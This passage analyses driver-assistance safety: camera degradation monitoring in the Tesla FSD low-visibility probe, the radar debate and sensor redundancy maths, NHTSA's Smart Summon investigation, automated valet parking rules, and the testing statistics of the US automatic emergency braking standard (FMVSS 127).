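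Software can detect glare by counting the pixels that have reached their maximum value, but an average over the whole image may miss a serious problem. In an image 1,280 pixels wide and 960 high that covers 50 degrees horizontally, a car 100 metres ahead takes up only about 570 pixels, or 0.05% of the total. A patch of glare can hide that car while leaving nearly all of the image unaffected, so the software has to check the area along the vehicle's own path separately.

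A third approach uses the network's own uncertainty. Engineers can train several networks on the same task and measure how far their outputs disagree, or they can watch for falling confidence scores. The detector scores only the objects it proposes, so if it misses the vehicle ahead entirely, there is no low score to detect. Several networks trained on the same data may also all miss the same vehicle, in which case their outputs would not disagree.

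Engineers can instead check whether an image resembles the training data. Some methods record the patterns of values that training images produce in the network's inner layers, then measure how far a new image's pattern lies from them. Other methods, such as the anomaly detector in the SMIRK safety case, train a second network to reconstruct familiar images and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Both kinds of method can flag harmless images and miss dangerous ones. An unusual mural beside the road can look nothing like the training data without affecting the car's driving. If the training data include plenty of fog, a foggy image will count as familiar, even though the fog still hides the car ahead.

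Tracking can also help the software detect when visibility is poor. If the track of a vehicle 40 metres ahead in the same lane ends, and the software has not detected the vehicle turning off or changing lanes, the cameras have most likely lost it. The car could then warn the driver and slow down instead of treating the lane as clear. This applies to the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle, but not to those in which it never detected one.

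Finally, engineers can train a classifier to predict from an image whether visibility is too poor. Tesla's "Vision Failsafe" and its successor, "Vision Failsafe Ranker", appear to be classifiers of this kind, since NHTSA asked Tesla for their training data, thresholds and counts of correct and false outputs. It also asked how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust.

Those counts matter because poor visibility is rare. Suppose the cameras cannot see well enough in 10 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A monitor that recognises 95% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the good ones gives about ten justified warnings and 20 false ones. Many drivers would soon ignore it. If engineers raise the warning threshold, the monitor might recognise only 70% of the bad minutes but raise a false alarm in only 0.2% of the good ones. It would then give seven justified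 warnings and about two false ones. Drivers will take these warnings more seriously, but they will get none in three of the ten bad minutes.

Even 95% could be misleading. The chance that the car misses a vehicle without a warning is

P(no warning and miss) = P(miss) × P(no warning, given a miss)

The last factor can be much higher than the monitor's average error rate of 5%, because the monitor and the detector use the same images. A patch of glare too small for the monitor to detect may still cover the vehicle ahead. Engineers therefore need to test the monitor on situations in which the detector failed. The nine crashes, selected because the system had failed in them, are a very small test of this kind, and Tesla's estimate of three in nine is a poor result for the update.

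The threshold also affects braking. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and any effect those changes had on missed detections.

### The dispute over camera-only perception

Musk justified switching off radar by saying that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He meant that radar was adding more noise than information. He also argued that because people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, cameras and an artificial neural network are the only route to a general solution for self-driving.

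The first point has some merit, since radar can confuse bridges and signs with stopped vehicles. An extra sensor can't make an estimate worse if the software weights it correctly, because the software could always give it a weight of zero. But correct weighting requires the software to estimate how reliable each sensor is at that moment, which means detecting when a sensor is degraded. Removing radar means Tesla no longer has to reconcile its data with the cameras', though complaints about false braking rose around the time Tesla removed it.

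The comparison with people is weaker. A human driver in fog usually recognises that she can't see far and slows down. A camera system would also need to detect reduced visibility and respond to it, and the investigation is about whether FSD can. People also crash in fog and glare, so matching their eyesight is a modest aim for a system that could use other sensors.

Tesla has also claimed that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that this experience lets FSD react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. More examples help a network detect a vehicle from faint traces in a hazy image, but not when the image contains no trace of it.

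Tesla also cites FSD's crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) reports the company's claim that supervised FSD was 4.1 times less likely to crash than manual driving over 100 million kilometres in Europe. Even if the comparison is fair, the figure measures the software and its supervising driver together, and an average can hide a high risk in fog. For example, if FSD's average crash rate is 1, the manual average is 4.1. If visibility is poor on 1% of the distance, an FSD rate of 20 there and 0.81 elsewhere would still average about 1. FSD would then crash nearly five times as often in poor visibility as manual drivers do on average. Manual drivers also crash more in fog, so a fair test would compare the two in the same conditions.

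Supporters of radar and lidar argue that they supply information when cameras cannot. Jalopnik argues that the conditions that trouble FSD's cameras have little effect on either sensor. This is broadly right for radar, but heavy fog does impair lidar. According to Electrek, Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers, who had warned that cameras alone would be vulnerable to environmental interference. *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis each use 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. It also quotes Musk as calling low-contrast animals in poor light the biggest obstacle for Tesla's cars at night.

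Radar would probably have helped in any FSD crash where glare or dust hid a moving vehicle. It is less likely to have helped with the pedestrian, who reflects radar weakly, or with stopped vehicles, which Ford's combination of radar and camera failed to recognise in time in Philadelphia. Tesla could check this in its own records, because some of its older cars have a radar that the company later switched off. NHTSA has requested validation results from before and after the change, which should reveal any such comparison.

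### How much a second sensor helps

If two sensors each miss 1% of vehicles and their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle in

1% × 1% = 0.01%

of cases, or one in 10,000. But some misses have a shared cause. Slush can cover the camera and the radar at once, for example. Reliability engineers often describe this with a factor β, the share of each sensor's misses that come from a cause affecting both. If each sensor misses a share q, the joint share is

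βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1% and β = 5%, this is 0.05% + 0.009%, or about 0.06%. The pair misses six times as many vehicles as independent sensors would, and most of those misses come from the shared causes. The shared causes also limit the benefit of better sensors. If engineers halve each sensor's miss rate to 0.5%, the joint rate falls to about 0.027%, a little less than half its earlier value, whereas with independent sensors it would fall to a quarter.

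Sensors of different types share fewer causes of failure. Suppose a camera misses 0.5% of vehicles in good visibility and 50% in strong glare, and glare is present 1% of the time. The camera then misses about 1% of vehicles overall. Adding a second camera with the same weakness reduces the share that both miss only to about 0.25%, even if the two fail independently within each condition, because both are so poor in glare. Adding instead a radar that misses 1% of vehicles in any light reduces it to about 0.01%. Tesla's additional cameras can help when dirt blocks one of them, but several cameras facing the same low sun will tend to fail together.

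These figures all assume that the car responds when either sensor detects a vehicle, which means it also responds to false detections from either one. If the maker requires the sensors to agree, as Ford does for emergency braking, false detections become rare, but the car misses every vehicle that either sensor misses. If two independent sensors each miss 1% of vehicles, the car misses nearly 2%, almost twice as many as with one sensor.

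A maker can avoid part of this trade-off by using radar to check the cameras but not to trigger hard braking. If the radar detects a moving vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera software detects nothing in the lane, the car can warn the driver and slow down gently. Engineers can set a lower threshold for this response than for hard braking. The check would be useful in crashes where FSD lost a moving vehicle in glare or dust, but NHTSA's summaries do not specify whether the vehicles FSD lost were moving.

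## Automated parking: Tesla's Smart Summon and driverless valet parking

A car that parks itself has to detect objects within a metre or two of itself. Fog and glare matter less at that range, but the car's cameras may have no view of the objects. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, released in September 2024, drives an empty car through a car park to its owner, who supervises by holding down a button in a phone app. NHTSA investigated this Level 2 system from January 2025 to April 2026 because cars had hit posts and parked vehicles. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz instead put the sensors in the car park building at Stuttgart airport, and the driver can leave while the car parks.

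### Objects close to the car

Many obstacles in a car park are small or thin. A short bollard may be lower than the car's bonnet, and a gate arm is a narrow bar that can block the lane in one image and hang overhead a second later. Parked cars can also hide a child until she steps out between them. Clearances are tight. A car 1.9 metres wide has 30 centimetres on each side in a 2.5-metre space, and its front swings outwards if it turns while reversing out. A position error that would be harmless on a motorway can therefore cause a scrape.

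The car's body blocks part of its cameras' view. Suppose a camera behind the windscreen is 1.4 metres above the ground and 1.5 metres behind the front edge of the bonnet, which is 0.8 metres high. The lowest line of sight over that edge drops 40 centimetres per metre and reaches the ground two metres ahead of the car. The camera cannot see any part of a half-metre bollard less than 75 centimetres ahead, or of an infant lying on the ground (about 20 centimetres high) less than 1.5 metres ahead. A camera in the front bumper would remove this blind zone, but similar ones can remain at the corners. The *Summon* page of Tesla's Model Y manual warns that the car cannot detect obstacles that are very narrow, hang from a ceiling, or are in blind spots near the front fenders.

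A moving car can use earlier detections to account for a bollard now hidden by its bonnet, but it cannot rely on them in the same way after being parked for hours, because someone may have left a trolley in front of it or a child may have sat down there.

Ultrasonic sensors help at this range, though they can also miss thin or low objects. The previous version of Smart Summon used them. *Tesla ‘Actually Smart Summon’ Real-World Test* (Dnistran, 2024) explains that Tesla had to rework the function for cameras because its new cars no longer had ultrasonic sensors.

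### Stopping from 6 mph

Dnistran gives the function's top speed as 6 mph (2.7 metres per second). With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs

2.7 × 0.5 + 2.7²/(2 × 7) ≈ 1.9 metres

to stop, compared with 39 metres from 45 mph. It covers 1.3 of the 1.9 metres before the brakes act, so a faster response would help more than stronger brakes.

The delay is longer if the owner has to stop the car. Suppose she takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the danger and release the button, and the app and brakes take another half second. In that case, the car travels 5.9 metres. It might also hit a nearby obstacle before reaching full speed. If it pulls away at 1 m/s² towards a bollard 75 centimetres ahead, it hits the bollard after 1.2 seconds, at less than 3 mph, before she has released the button.

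At 6 mph a car has about a fifty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, so a collision does less damage, and the software needs to recognise obstacles only a few metres away. But low speed does not improve detection, so the car still cannot detect a child if the bonnet hides her from the only camera facing her.

The energy comparison is also a poor guide to how badly a car can injure someone on the ground. A car moving at walking pace can crush a small child under its wheel, because the injury comes mostly from the car's weight. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco never exceeded 7.7 mph while it dragged the pedestrian.

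### The Summon investigation

On 6 January 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24033) of about 2,585,000 Teslas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists one complaint and at least three media reports about Actually Smart Summon, all involving cars that failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. Owners had also sent the agency 12 complaints about similar crashes with the older Smart Summon.

Tesla had not reported any of these crashes under the federal reporting rules for Level 2 systems. Those rules cover only crashes on publicly accessible roads, and Tesla intends Summon for private car parks and driveways, so it may not have to report many such crashes.

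Ten days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) defined the alleged defect to include the operator as well as the car. The definition covers failures to detect or respond to the surroundings, too little operator awareness or reaction time, and delays or lost connections in the app. For each crash, the agency asked for the impact speed and when the operator released the button. This information would separate crashes in which the operator never reacted from those in which the operator reacted but the car stopped too late.

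The agency closed the case on 3 April 2026, after 15 months. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. All but 17 of the incidents came from Tesla's records. The cars most often hit parking gates, adjacent parked vehicles and short bollards, typically early in a session. This pattern fits the weakness of a parked car's memory, but the agency did not examine that explanation.

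NHTSA also found that the app did not give users a complete view around the car, which made it hard to tell whether the car was about to hit something, for instance while reversing close to a kerb. Users may also find this hard to judge when watching the car directly. InsideEVs' *How Does Tesla's Summon Feature Work?* gives the maximum range as 85 metres, at which a 30-centimetre gap takes up 0.2 degrees of the user's view, less than half the width of the full moon.

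In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit unoccupied parked vehicles. As in the Full Self-Driving crashes, the monitor for camera blockage failed along with the object detector. The users were supposed to compensate for both failures, but neither stopped the car, although both could see in the app that snow was blocking the camera.

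### What the six updates changed

Tesla sent six software updates to the cars during the investigation, the first two only nine days after it began. A change log in NHTSA's public file describes them.

| Sent to cars in 2025 | Change | Tesla's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January (two updates) | Switched off a supplementary blockage check near closed garage doors, indoors and in tunnels | Other checks are more accurate there |
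| 20 and 30 January | Made the front camera's visibility checks stricter | Fewer missed blockages from snow or condensation |
| 6 February | Installed a new occupancy network | Better detection in general, above all of moving gates |
| 11 September | Made the car respond to filled space that the software identifies as a gate | Better response to gates |

NHTSA's closing summary describes the 15 January updates as improvements to blockage detection, but according to the log, they switch a detector off in certain places. The detector probably misclassified a plain garage door close to the lens as a covered camera, so switching it off would prevent false alarms. Switching it off would not have helped in a snowy car park, and could even leave a real blockage undetected when a car with snow on its lens drives into a garage, unless the remaining checks catch it.

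The occupancy network estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled. An ordinary detector is trained to detect particular classes of object, and may miss a bollard unlike any in its training images. An occupancy network typically divides the space into a grid of small cells and estimates the probability that each is filled. The car can then avoid the filled cells without identifying the object. The Cruise taxi used a similar approach when it braked for something unidentified in its path.

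Thin objects are still difficult. If the cells are 30 centimetres wide, a gate arm 10 centimetres thick fills only a ninth of each cell it crosses. The network may classify these cells as empty. If it classifies them as full, the arm appears three times its real thickness, and the car may avoid gaps it could safely pass through. Smaller cells reduce both errors but require more computation. Tesla calls the new network "SDF 11.7". "SDF" probably stands for signed distance field, which stores the distance from each point to the nearest surface. Such a field can locate a thin bar more precisely than a record of full and empty cells.

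The software needs to recognise a gate to predict that an arm is about to come down into space that is empty now. In its September update, seven months after installing a network that did not depend on classes, Tesla brought back class-based detection by adding detections from a separate neural network. This network apparently labels some of the filled space as "gate" so that the car can respond accordingly.

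None of the six updates specifically addresses bollards, the blind spots near the fenders or the app's incomplete view. The new occupancy network may detect bollards better, but neither Tesla's log nor NHTSA's summary gives figures. The agency had asked for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update, but the summary includes neither.

### What "a fraction of 1%" says about a child

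NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor. The agency wrote that "a fraction of 1%" of "millions of Summon sessions" had led to an incident, and added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that Tesla did not have to issue a recall.

The phrase is much vaguer than the agency's data. In two million sessions, 159 incidents would be a rate of 0.008%, or about one in 12,600, while a rate of 1% would mean 20,000 incidents. The public cannot calculate the real rate because Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the number, duration and total distance of sessions confidential. The incident count is also uncertain, because owners have little reason to report minor damage such as a scrape against a bollard in their own driveway.

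A rate per session can also make a short trip look safer than it is. If the two million sessions averaged 50 metres, the cars drove 100,000 kilometres and crashed about once every 1,000 kilometres. Comparing this rate with ordinary driving would be unfair, because nearly all of the distance is close manoeuvring. The right comparison is with people parking similar cars in similar places, but they don't report most of their scrapes either.

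For child safety, the important number is how often the car fails to stop when a child is in its way. Suppose a child is in the way in one session in 100,000. Two million sessions would then include only 20 such encounters. Even if the car and its user together failed to stop in one encounter out of seven, there would be about a 5% chance that no child was hit. The absence of injuries therefore does not rule out a failure rate this high.

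The crashes with bollards don't establish that rate either. Training data for driving usually contain far more people than bollards, so a network may well detect a toddler but miss a post of the same height. Owners are probably more careful with children nearby, and the tester whose video Dnistran describes saw "a huge bias toward pedestrian safety". But a blind zone hides a child as completely as a bollard, and a child can walk into it after the car last checked. In its manual, Tesla tells users to take extreme caution around children.

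A test with a child-sized dummy at different positions around a parked car would give much better evidence than the count of injuries. NHTSA asked Tesla how Summon detects pedestrians, but reported no such test in its closing summary, and Tesla requested confidentiality for its validation methods and the function's safeguards. The agency's decision is consistent with its ranking of defects by frequency and severity. But the severity it observed depended both on the cars' low speed and on what happened to be next to them.

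### Keeping the driver close: UN Regulation 79

UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, limits how far the driver can be from the car in the many countries that apply it. It treats remote-controlled parking as a steering function for speeds up to 10 km/h. The driver must hold the control throughout, and the car must stop if the driver lets go or moves out of range, or if the connection drops. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13 and 13-H* (2018), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, the electronic parking brake must also engage once the manoeuvre has finished and the ignition is off.

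The maximum range between the phone and the car is six metres. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, the usable range is only two or three metres, because makers have to allow for inaccurate radio measurements of the distance to the phone. The limit affected the older Smart Summon in some countries. According to a Tesla release note reproduced by the website Not a Tesla App, the phone had to stay within six metres of the car, and the car would travel no more than 20 metres per session.

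The Hong Kong Transport Department limits remote-controlled parking to 2 km/h and 12 metres of travel, and requires a means of avoiding obstacles. At 2 km/h, a car whose owner needs two seconds to stop it travels just over a metre, compared with 5.9 metres at 6 mph.

In May 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles was considering a proposal to raise the six-metre limit to 15 metres. Supporters argue that a driver with more range has to move around less and can choose a position with a better view. This argument has some merit, since a person two metres from one corner of a car cannot see the opposite corner. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they also argue that longer-range systems have been in use for years "without negative feedback or identified safety threats". If that claim is meant to include Summon, it is hard to reconcile with the 97 crashes, though nobody was hurt and Summon's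 range is far longer than 15 metres.

Another proposal, from the car supplier and manufacturer associations CLEPA and OICA, would let the driver slow or stop the car during the manoeuvre earlier than the system otherwise would, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025).

### Sensors in the building: Stuttgart airport

A driverless valet system must detect every obstacle itself because nobody is supervising the car. On 30 November 2022, Bosch announced that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) had approved its joint system with Mercedes-Benz for the P6 garage at Stuttgart airport. Bosch's *World first* describes it as the world's first Level 4 parking function officially approved for commercial use. The legal basis was a July 2021 German law on driverless vehicles and a 2022 directive that sets the requirements for these vehicles. KBA's *National type approval for motor vehicles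 with a fully automated driving function* states that the authority also requires an initial assessment of the manufacturer.

The driver books a space, leaves the car in a drop-off area and starts the manoeuvre from an app once everyone is out. The system checks that the route is clear before it takes control. Sensors in the garage then monitor the driving corridor and its surroundings, and the car uses the information they send to steer, accelerate and brake. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops until the route is clear. Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking* describes a pilot phase with new video cameras in the garage and, initially, two parking spaces.

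Fixed sensors can cover the area next to the car's bumper, which its own cameras may not see. They also have a constant background, so software can compare the current scene with the empty one and detect an unfamiliar object without identifying it. But pillars and parked cars block views, and a camera on the ceiling can't see a child underneath a car. The information also has to reach the car by radio, and at 6 mph every tenth of a second of delay adds 27 centimetres to the stopping distance.

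The approval applies only where this equipment exists. Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) reports that the approval covered only one garage and that customers needed an S-Class or EQS built in July 2022 or later. This narrow operational design domain makes validation much easier, because engineers can test every ramp and corner the car will use, but each further garage needs its own sensors and checks. Bosch planned to equip several hundred garages worldwide within a few years.

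There is little public evidence of how the system has performed since then. *Αυτόνομη στάθμευση*, a 2026 article on the Greek news site Dnews, described it as already operating in Stuttgart but gave no number of trips or incidents. The system's safety record is therefore harder to judge than Summon's.

### Tests with an infant

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2023), known as ISO 23374-1, sets requirements for automated valet parking, including the lighting and stop devices in the garage. ISO published it in July 2023, eight months after the Stuttgart announcement, so the finished standard cannot have been the basis for that approval. It covers systems in which a service provider takes authority over the car. It excludes driverless operation that the user starts directly, so it does not cover Summon. A separate standard, ISO 20900, covers parking supervised by a remote driver who has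 the car in their line of sight (ISO, 2023).

The test scenes in ISO 23374-1 address the risk that injury counts do not rule out. They include an infant in a parking spot, beside a parked car, behind a curve or lying partly under a vehicle, and a child crossing the car's path. Most of the tests refer to a speed that the system chooses for the situation, such as a lower speed before a blind corner.

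*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in March, takes a similar approach. It lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars with automated valet parking, whether or not they rely on sensors in the building. It caps their speed at 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The speed cap alone is not enough to meet this requirement, because a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about nine metres to stop, assuming the same half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s². If a child could step out one metre ahead, the car would have to be travelling at less than 6 km/h to stop in time.

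The tests cover several of the weaknesses found in Summon. Testers place an object near the parked car to check that it does not start moving, cover its sensors while it is driving, and put low-contrast objects in its path. They also interrupt the radio link and create faults in the garage's equipment.

Many of these tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the function can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies that size, so it could choose a standing child and pass even if its system would miss an infant lying on the ground. Approval authorities can prevent this because they set the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios, including one from ISO's list in which an infant is partly under a parked car.

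## Testing the whole function: the US rule on automatic emergency braking

A track test of automatic emergency braking (AEB) checks whether a car stops before it hits a dummy. The testers don't need to know which sensors the car has or how its neural network recognises people. In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a set of such tests as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which makes AEB compulsory on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Carmakers challenged the rule in court, and in November 2026 the agency proposed a two-year delay.

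### How a track test works

Testers drive the car towards a soft target at a set speed, usually with a robot working the steering and pedals. The vehicle target is a foam car on a low platform, built to resemble a real car to cameras and radar. The pedestrian target is a mannequin with moving legs, which is pulled into the car's path by a platform or belt. Testers time this so that a car that doesn't brake will hit the mannequin at a chosen point on the front bumper.

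The same test works for cars with and without radar. The regulator doesn't have to trust the maker's account of its software, and can repeat the test after an over-the-air update. This suits self-certification, since American law requires safety standards to be objective and a maker has to know in advance what its cars must do. But a pass doesn't show why the car braked, so a network that recognises only the mannequin gets the same result as one that recognises people.

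### What the standard requires

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). The car must avoid all contact with the target in these tests:

| Target | Light | Speed of the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | Day | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h with weak braking by the driver |
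| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | Day | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h with weak braking by the driver |
| Vehicle ahead that brakes | Day | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing from the right | Day and dark | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Adult running from the left | Day | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | Day | 10 to 50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the car's path | Day and dark | 10 to 55 km/h |
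| Adult walking along the road ahead | Day and dark | 10 to 65 km/h |

In the tests with weak braking, the robot responds to the collision warning but brakes too gently to stop in time, so AEB has to supply the remaining braking needed. The top speed of 100 km/h (62 mph) applies only when the driver is already braking. Testers run the tests held in darkness with low beams and again with high beams.

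The standard also requires AEB to operate over a wider range of speeds than the tests cover, from 6.2 to 90 mph for vehicles and up to 45.3 mph for pedestrians, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. Above the test speeds, the car must brake for an imminent collision, but no test measures how well. The two Ford BlueCruise crashes happened at over 70 mph in the dark, while the tests with vehicle targets are in daylight at no more than 62 mph. The lack of testing at higher speeds matters because about 40% of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened on roads with speed limits above 60 mph, according to the analysis behind the rule.

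Two further tests check for false detections. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks; in the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. AEB fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration. The plate is a sensible test of radar because it gives a strong echo, but it is a poor test of a camera-based system that brakes for shadows, as many Tesla owners seemed to describe. A car could pass both tests and still brake unnecessarily once a day.

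The standard also requires the car to warn the driver when AEB malfunctions, including when something such as snow blocks a sensor. This is a limited form of degradation detection, because the car doesn't have to detect that fog has shortened its sensors' range.

NHTSA allows no failed test runs. A manufacturer certifies that its cars will avoid contact at any speed in the rule's speed ranges, and one collision in the agency's own tests can be enough to show that the cars do not comply.

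### Petitions, a lawsuit and a proposed delay

AEB was already common before the rule. *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that 20 carmakers voluntarily promised in 2016 to fit it to nearly all their American vehicles by 2022. By late 2023, each had fitted it to at least 95% of them. The promise did not guarantee that the systems worked well, and in 2021 Congress told NHTSA to set minimum standards. In 2023 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers three years to comply, and the final rule gave them five.

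In June 2024, several manufacturers and the main carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In its November 2024 reply, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning lights and sounds, corrected an error in the test with the child behind parked cars, and removed unnecessary wording. It denied the other requests. NHTSA (2025) later moved the effective date of these changes to 20 March 2025 but kept the 2029 deadline.

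On 17 January 2025, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the government asked the court on 24 February to put the case on hold, and the court agreed four days later. The court had not ruled on the standard when the agency published its proposed delay. In March 2026, the government told the court that it was preparing amendments.

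On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The original deadlines stand until the agency issues a final rule, although the headline of its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final. The agency still has to consider public comments, which are open for 60 days after official publication. The proposal would also clarify how far the speed may vary in a test and add procedures for checking the malfunction warning. The required speeds would stay the same for now, though the agency has asked for evidence on whether they are practicable and how often AEB brakes unnecessarily.

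The government has also postponed new pedestrian AEB tests in its voluntary star-rating programme by one model year, from 2026 to 2027 (NHTSA, 2025).

### Is 62 mph unrealistic?

NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Saving 360 lives would be a little under 1% of the 39,254 deaths in American motor vehicle crashes in 2024. The share is small partly because most new cars already have some form of AEB. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, gives the estimated cost as $354 million a year, or $23 for each of about 15.5 million new vehicles. The estimated net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes is $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, so the rule would be worthwhile even if the cost were several times NHTSA's estimate.

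The carmakers' main objection is that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology, especially the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Some independent evidence supports this. In 2024 the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four new cars towards a stopped target. All four avoided it at up to 35 mph and three did at 45 mph, but none did at 55 mph. NHTSA's preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles also found that AEB could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

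AAA's drivers did not brake, whereas the federal tests above 50 mph include some braking by the driver, so the AAA result at 55 mph does not directly test the standard. The result at 45 mph, where one of the four cars failed to avoid a collision, is more relevant because the standard requires avoidance at that speed without any help from the driver.

The carmakers also argue that cars meeting the standard would brake in an "unpredictable and erratic" way. Some arithmetic shows why this could happen. To stop just short of a stationary vehicle at speed v with deceleration a, a car must start braking when the time to collision is

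t = v/2a

With hard braking at 8 m/s², this is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h, before any delay. Steering round the vehicle takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, if the car has to move two metres sideways at 5 m/s². Above about 50 km/h, AEB therefore has to brake while the driver could still steer away, and it may brake when a driver closes in on a slow car before changing lanes.

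This is a real drawback of the standard, but better software can reduce it. The car can check whether the driver is turning the wheel, has used the indicator or is pressing the accelerator, and hold off braking if so. The objection also barely applies to the tests at up to 100 km/h in which the driver is already braking weakly.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that five years was long enough to comply, given that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. But that figure shows only how many cars have a system, and the dispute is about how well the systems perform. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer and safety organisations, also finds it inconsistent to delay the rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too. This raises a fair question about the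 government's priorities, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary cars can comply, because robotaxis can carry far more expensive sensors and slow down early, whereas AEB has to wait until a collision is imminent.

NHTSA justifies the delay with the concern, quoted in Land Line, that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them. Makers also choose sensors years before a car goes on sale, so a car designed in 2026 may already be hard to change for 2029. The delay would be easier to defend if the agency had published which tests current cars fail, and by how much. If most failures were at night, for instance, it could keep the 2029 deadline for the daylight tests.

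### The European alternatives

UN Regulation 152, which Europe and Japan apply through type approval, is less strict than the US rule. An unladen car must avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 40 km/h. At 60 km/h, it may still hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h. The pedestrian test uses a child-sized dummy in daylight.

It is reasonable to allow a slower impact. Suppose AEB is designed to brake a car at 8 m/s² from 80 km/h and stop it just short of the target, but starts 0.2 seconds late. The car hits the target at 30 km/h. It has lost 86% of its kinetic energy, which could well save lives, but it fails FMVSS 127 just as a car that never braked would. The American rule pushes makers towards a larger safety margin, which means earlier braking and probably more false detections.

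The UN regulation also allows some failures. Testers run each scenario twice, and if the car fails once, they may run it a third time. The car passes the scenario if two runs succeed. No more than 10% of all runs with vehicle targets may fail, and no more than 10% of those with pedestrian targets.

Euro NCAP publishes star ratings and cannot keep a car off the market. It can therefore set tests that many cars fail and give partial credit for slowing down. Its pedestrian tests have included darkness since 2018, and also cover cars that turn into a side road or reverse towards someone. A good rating helps sell a car, so makers design for these tests, but a maker of cheap cars may accept fewer stars.

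### What passing proves

Suppose a car's AEB fails in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes five runs out of five is

0.9⁵ = 59%

Five runs without a failure therefore can't distinguish this car from a much better one. The table shows how the chance of passing every run depends on the true failure rate.

| Failure rate per run | Passes 5 of 5 | Passes 20 of 20 | Passes 100 of 100 |
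|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Practically never |
| 50% | 3% | Practically never | Practically never |

Turning the calculation round gives an upper limit for the failure rate. If a car has passed n runs without a failure, the highest rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes all n runs of a scenario, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is roughly 3/n for large n, as with kilometres driven. Five clean runs give a limit of 45% (3/n would give 60%, because the approximation is poor for small n). It takes 59 clean runs to bring the limit below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. No regulator runs each scenario 299 times, so a pass in a few runs rules out only systems that fail often.

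Under the UN procedure, a car that fails one run in ten would pass any given scenario 97% of the time, because the procedure allows a third attempt. The procedure also caps failed runs at 10%, so the car would be borderline overall.

The American approach puts more pressure on the maker than these numbers suggest. Suppose NHTSA tests a car once in each of 30 combinations of target, speed and light. A car that fails one run in ten would pass all 30 only 4% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing them all, it must fail no more than about one run in 580. To show that from track tests alone, the maker would need around 1,750 runs without a failure in each combination, so it will probably rely on simulation as well. The agency learns little about any one scenario from its 30 runs, but the risk of failing gives the maker a reason to learn much more.

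All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the maker has not selected the software for its results on the same test. Repeated runs on one afternoon share the same dummy, track and sunlight, so 100 of them may provide little more information than ten. Selection matters because even a version that fails half the time has a 3% chance of passing five out of five runs. If engineers try 20 such versions and keep any that passes, there is a 47% chance that they keep at least one. They can guard against this by running the chosen version again on tests they didn't use to choose it.

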